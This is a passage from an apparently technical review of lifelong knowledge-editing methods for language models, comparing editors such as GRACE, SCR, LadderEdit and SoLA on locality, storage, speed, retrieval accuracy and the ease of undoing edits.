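| GRACE | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 51.8% | 67.2% |
| SCR | 64.7% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.7% | 1.3% |

The paper calls SCR's locality highly competitive, but after a sequence of edits SCR changed more than half of the answers to out-of-scope questions. SCR is meant to give the base model only the question in these cases, which should have left the answer unchanged. The second step must therefore often have accepted a statement it should have rejected. More stored statements give it more chances to do so, which would explain the drop in locality from 64.7% to 46.0%.

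The 98% locality in He and colleagues' study is compatible with this result because the study counted only answers that were correct before editing and became wrong. Many of the changed answers may have been wrong already, or may have differed only in wording. SCR seems to do little harm to what the model knows, but it doesn't preserve the model's behaviour as GRACE does.

### Real changes from Wikidata

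An operator would not need to make edits like DiCaprio's Syrian citizenship. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) instead used real changes to Wikidata to build WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for comparing editors with retrieval and with continued fine-tuning at a scale that matters in practice. Its first version has more than 500,000 questions and answers, hundreds of times as many as the zsRE tests above, and an automatic pipeline can extend it as Wikidata changes.

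*LadderEdit* gives results for 50,000 of these edits on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its system stores a separate compressed LoRA adapter for each edit.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| LadderEdit | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LadderEdit had an advantage because it was given the right adapter for each question, while the other three methods had to find the edit themselves. In a smaller test with 1,000 zsRE edits, LadderEdit's average score was 0.95 with the right adapter supplied and between 0.88 and 0.92 when a retriever had to find it. The loss would probably be larger with 50,000 adapters to choose from. HoReN, which does its own matching, had trouble with questions about edited subjects after only 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits.

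An adapter bank therefore needs a retriever, as SCR does, but it retrieves a set of weights instead of a sentence. It is only worth using if those weights can do something that a sentence in the prompt cannot.

### What a specialized editor could do better

Editing may answer questions faster than retrieval because it doesn't lengthen the prompt each time. Ren and colleagues timed SCR and AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 with 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per answer, while SCR added edits almost instantly but took 1.75 seconds per answer. AlphaEdit saves 0.92 seconds per answer, so it makes up the time spent on all 1,000 edits after about 15,000 answers, which a busy service would reach quickly.

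Most of SCR's extra time probably comes from calling the base model twice. Retrieving ten statements instead of one increased the time per answer only from 1.74 to 1.81 seconds. A small classifier like SERAC's could replace the first call, but the operator would have to train it. Avoiding a longer prompt matters more for whole documents. Doc-to-LoRA used less than a tenth of the extra memory required to put a document in the prompt.

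Models sometimes ignore the text in their prompts, which is another argument for specialized editors. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking*, ICE always supplied the right fact, yet its reliability ranged from 54% to 87% across four models and two datasets. SCR had to find the fact first but was more reliable than ICE in every case. On the reasoning model, SCR scored 90% and 84% on the two datasets, compared with 66% and 54% for ICE. SCR's instruction to answer from the "Updated Fact" is a likely reason, so better instructions may solve much of the problem without an editor.

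Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an edit either. One edit was meant to make the reasoning model answer that Dagobert was the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", rejected the name and answered Clovis I, which was also wrong. On 100 zsRE edits, GRACE's reliability with this model was 38%. SERAC and INLAY give an operator more control because they don't depend on the base model to apply the edit, but their answers also don't draw on the base model's knowledge.

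A specialized editor is most clearly justified when the model cannot follow a prompt. The BERT model that sorts Supreme Court cases outputs only a topic, so it would treat a sentence about a new category as more text to classify. GRACE can still correct the model by changing an activation inside one layer.

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, did better on the same task with SoLA. SoLA trains a small LoRA adapter for each edit and stores the last token's activation as its key. The first edited layer compares each new input with the keys, switches on the nearest adapter if the distance is below 0.01, and passes this decision to the later layers. It therefore needs no separate retriever. SoLA was right on 95% of the edited court cases and 97% of the others, compared with 82% and 81% for GRACE. (The paper's main table seems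 to have these two columns swapped, since its GRACE figures match the original study only in this order.)

SoLA's results don't show that it would beat SERAC, because the scores it lists for SERAC are those of Defer, the simplified editor from the GRACE study. SoLA's cutoff of 0.01 is very strict, so it may miss many rephrasings. Its three basic measures cover edited and unedited data but not held-out rephrasings.

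### Growth and search

An adapter bank takes up far more space than a list of sentences. In the LadderEdit experiments, 10,000 full adapters for Llama 3 8B required 100.93 GB, or about 10 MB per edit. Based on SERAC, an edit stored as text with an embedding needs a few kilobytes, so 10,000 would fit in about 30 MB. Merging the adapters would save space but lose much of their information.

LadderEdit instead lowers the rank of each adapter as far as that edit allows. It first trains a full adapter, then scores each lower rank r:

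score(r) = tail(r) ÷ (margin + ε)

The tail is the share of the adapter's strength that rank r leaves out. The margin is how far the full adapter exceeds the required minimum on its weakest measure among reliability, generalization and locality. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a lower rank leaves out 10% of the strength, a margin of 0.2 gives a score of about 0.5, while a margin of 0.02 gives about 5. LadderEdit picks the lowest rank whose score is below a threshold, tests it on sample questions, and raises the rank one step at a time until the adapter passes or is back at full size.

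Rank 1 was enough for 81% of zsRE edits and 76% of CounterFact edits. Storage for 10,000 edits fell to 19.44 GB, while the time to add an edit rose from 86 to 124 milliseconds. With 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3, the compressed adapters scored the same as the full ones on all three measures.

Compressing every adapter works better than keeping only some of them. In a test with 512 edits, storing about 91 full adapters and discarding the rest scored 0.42 on zsRE. Storing all 512 at rank 1 took less space and scored 0.77, and LadderEdit scored 0.87 in the same space as the 91 full adapters. Still, 19.44 GB is more than 600 times the space the same edits would need as text.

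Search time is a smaller concern at the sizes tested so far. When SCR retrieved three statements per answer, growing its list from 100 to 1,000 statements raised the time per answer from 1.67 to 1.75 seconds and left memory use unchanged. GRACE's slowdown stayed constant up to about 4,500 entries.

Accuracy falls more than speed as the list grows. SCR's reliability on zsRE fell from 97.0% with ten statements to 95.0% with 100, 90.8% with 500 and 84.4% with 1,301. Longer lists contain more statements that resemble the question, so the right one is more likely to drop out of the top results or be passed over for a similar one in the second step. Retrieval quality would matter even more with 50,000 edits.

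### Outdated entries, deletion and a new base model

He et al. write that SCR prefers the more recent of two conflicting facts, but they didn't test this, and the prompts don't include dates or tell the model to choose the newer statement. If the list named both Boris Johnson and Liz Truss as prime minister, nothing in the prompt would indicate which was current. SERAC and HoReN have the same problem, but it is easier to fix with text, because an operator can search the list for the old statement and replace it, or add a date to each entry.

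Edits stored as text are also the easiest to undo. Operators could already delete entries from SERAC's list and, with some complications, from GRACE's codebook before SoLA, which Luo and colleagues present as the first editor with reversible edits. SoLA improves on GRACE by keeping each edit's adapter and keys unchanged when later edits arrive. MELO, an earlier adapter bank, groups its edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as it adds more edits. Luo and colleagues found that the more the centres moved, the more questions reached the wrong adapter.

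Their demonstration of deletion was very small. They edited a T5 model's answers to five zsRE questions, then deleted the keys for four of them. The model's answer to which constellation contains Nu Cancri was Hydra before the edit, Cancer after it, and Hydra again after the key was deleted. The other three answers also reverted, and the fifth edit kept working. An edit trained on several wordings has a key for each, so the operator would need to delete all of them. Deleting the keys also leaves the adapter in storage, which matters if the edit contained personal data.

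Retrieval has its largest advantage when the operator replaces the base model. The same list of statements works with any model that can read it, and a better model may use it better. On Wiki-Counterfact, SCR's reliability rose from 52.3% with Llama 2 to 92.4% with Llama 3.1. SERAC can also move to a new base model, but its second model stays as weak as before. GRACE's activations and an adapter bank's weights fit only the model they came from. At LadderEdit's speed, rebuilding 10,000 adapters would take about 20 minutes if the operator had kept the original edits as text. MEND's hypernetwork would need retraining before it could make any edits.

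| Method | Parts besides the base model | Training data besides the edits | Storage per edit | How to undo an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | hypernetwork, needed only while editing | practice edits, rephrasings and unrelated questions | none, since the edit is in the base weights | restore an earlier copy of the weights and redo any later edits |
| SERAC | classifier, second model and list of edits | practice edits with in-scope and out-of-scope questions | about 3 KB | delete the entry from the list |
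| GRACE | codebook in one layer | none, though outside data helps to set the radius | at most 1,537 numbers (about 6 KB) in a small T5 model, more in larger ones | delete the codebook entry and redo other edits that shared it |
| Adapter bank | router or retriever, and an adapter for each edit | none for SoLA; test questions for each edit in LadderEdit | about 10 MB, or 2 MB with LadderEdit (Llama 3 8B) | delete the adapter and all its keys |
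| Prompt retrieval (SCR) | off-the-shelf retriever and list of statements | none | a sentence and its embedding, a few KB | delete the sentence and its embedding |
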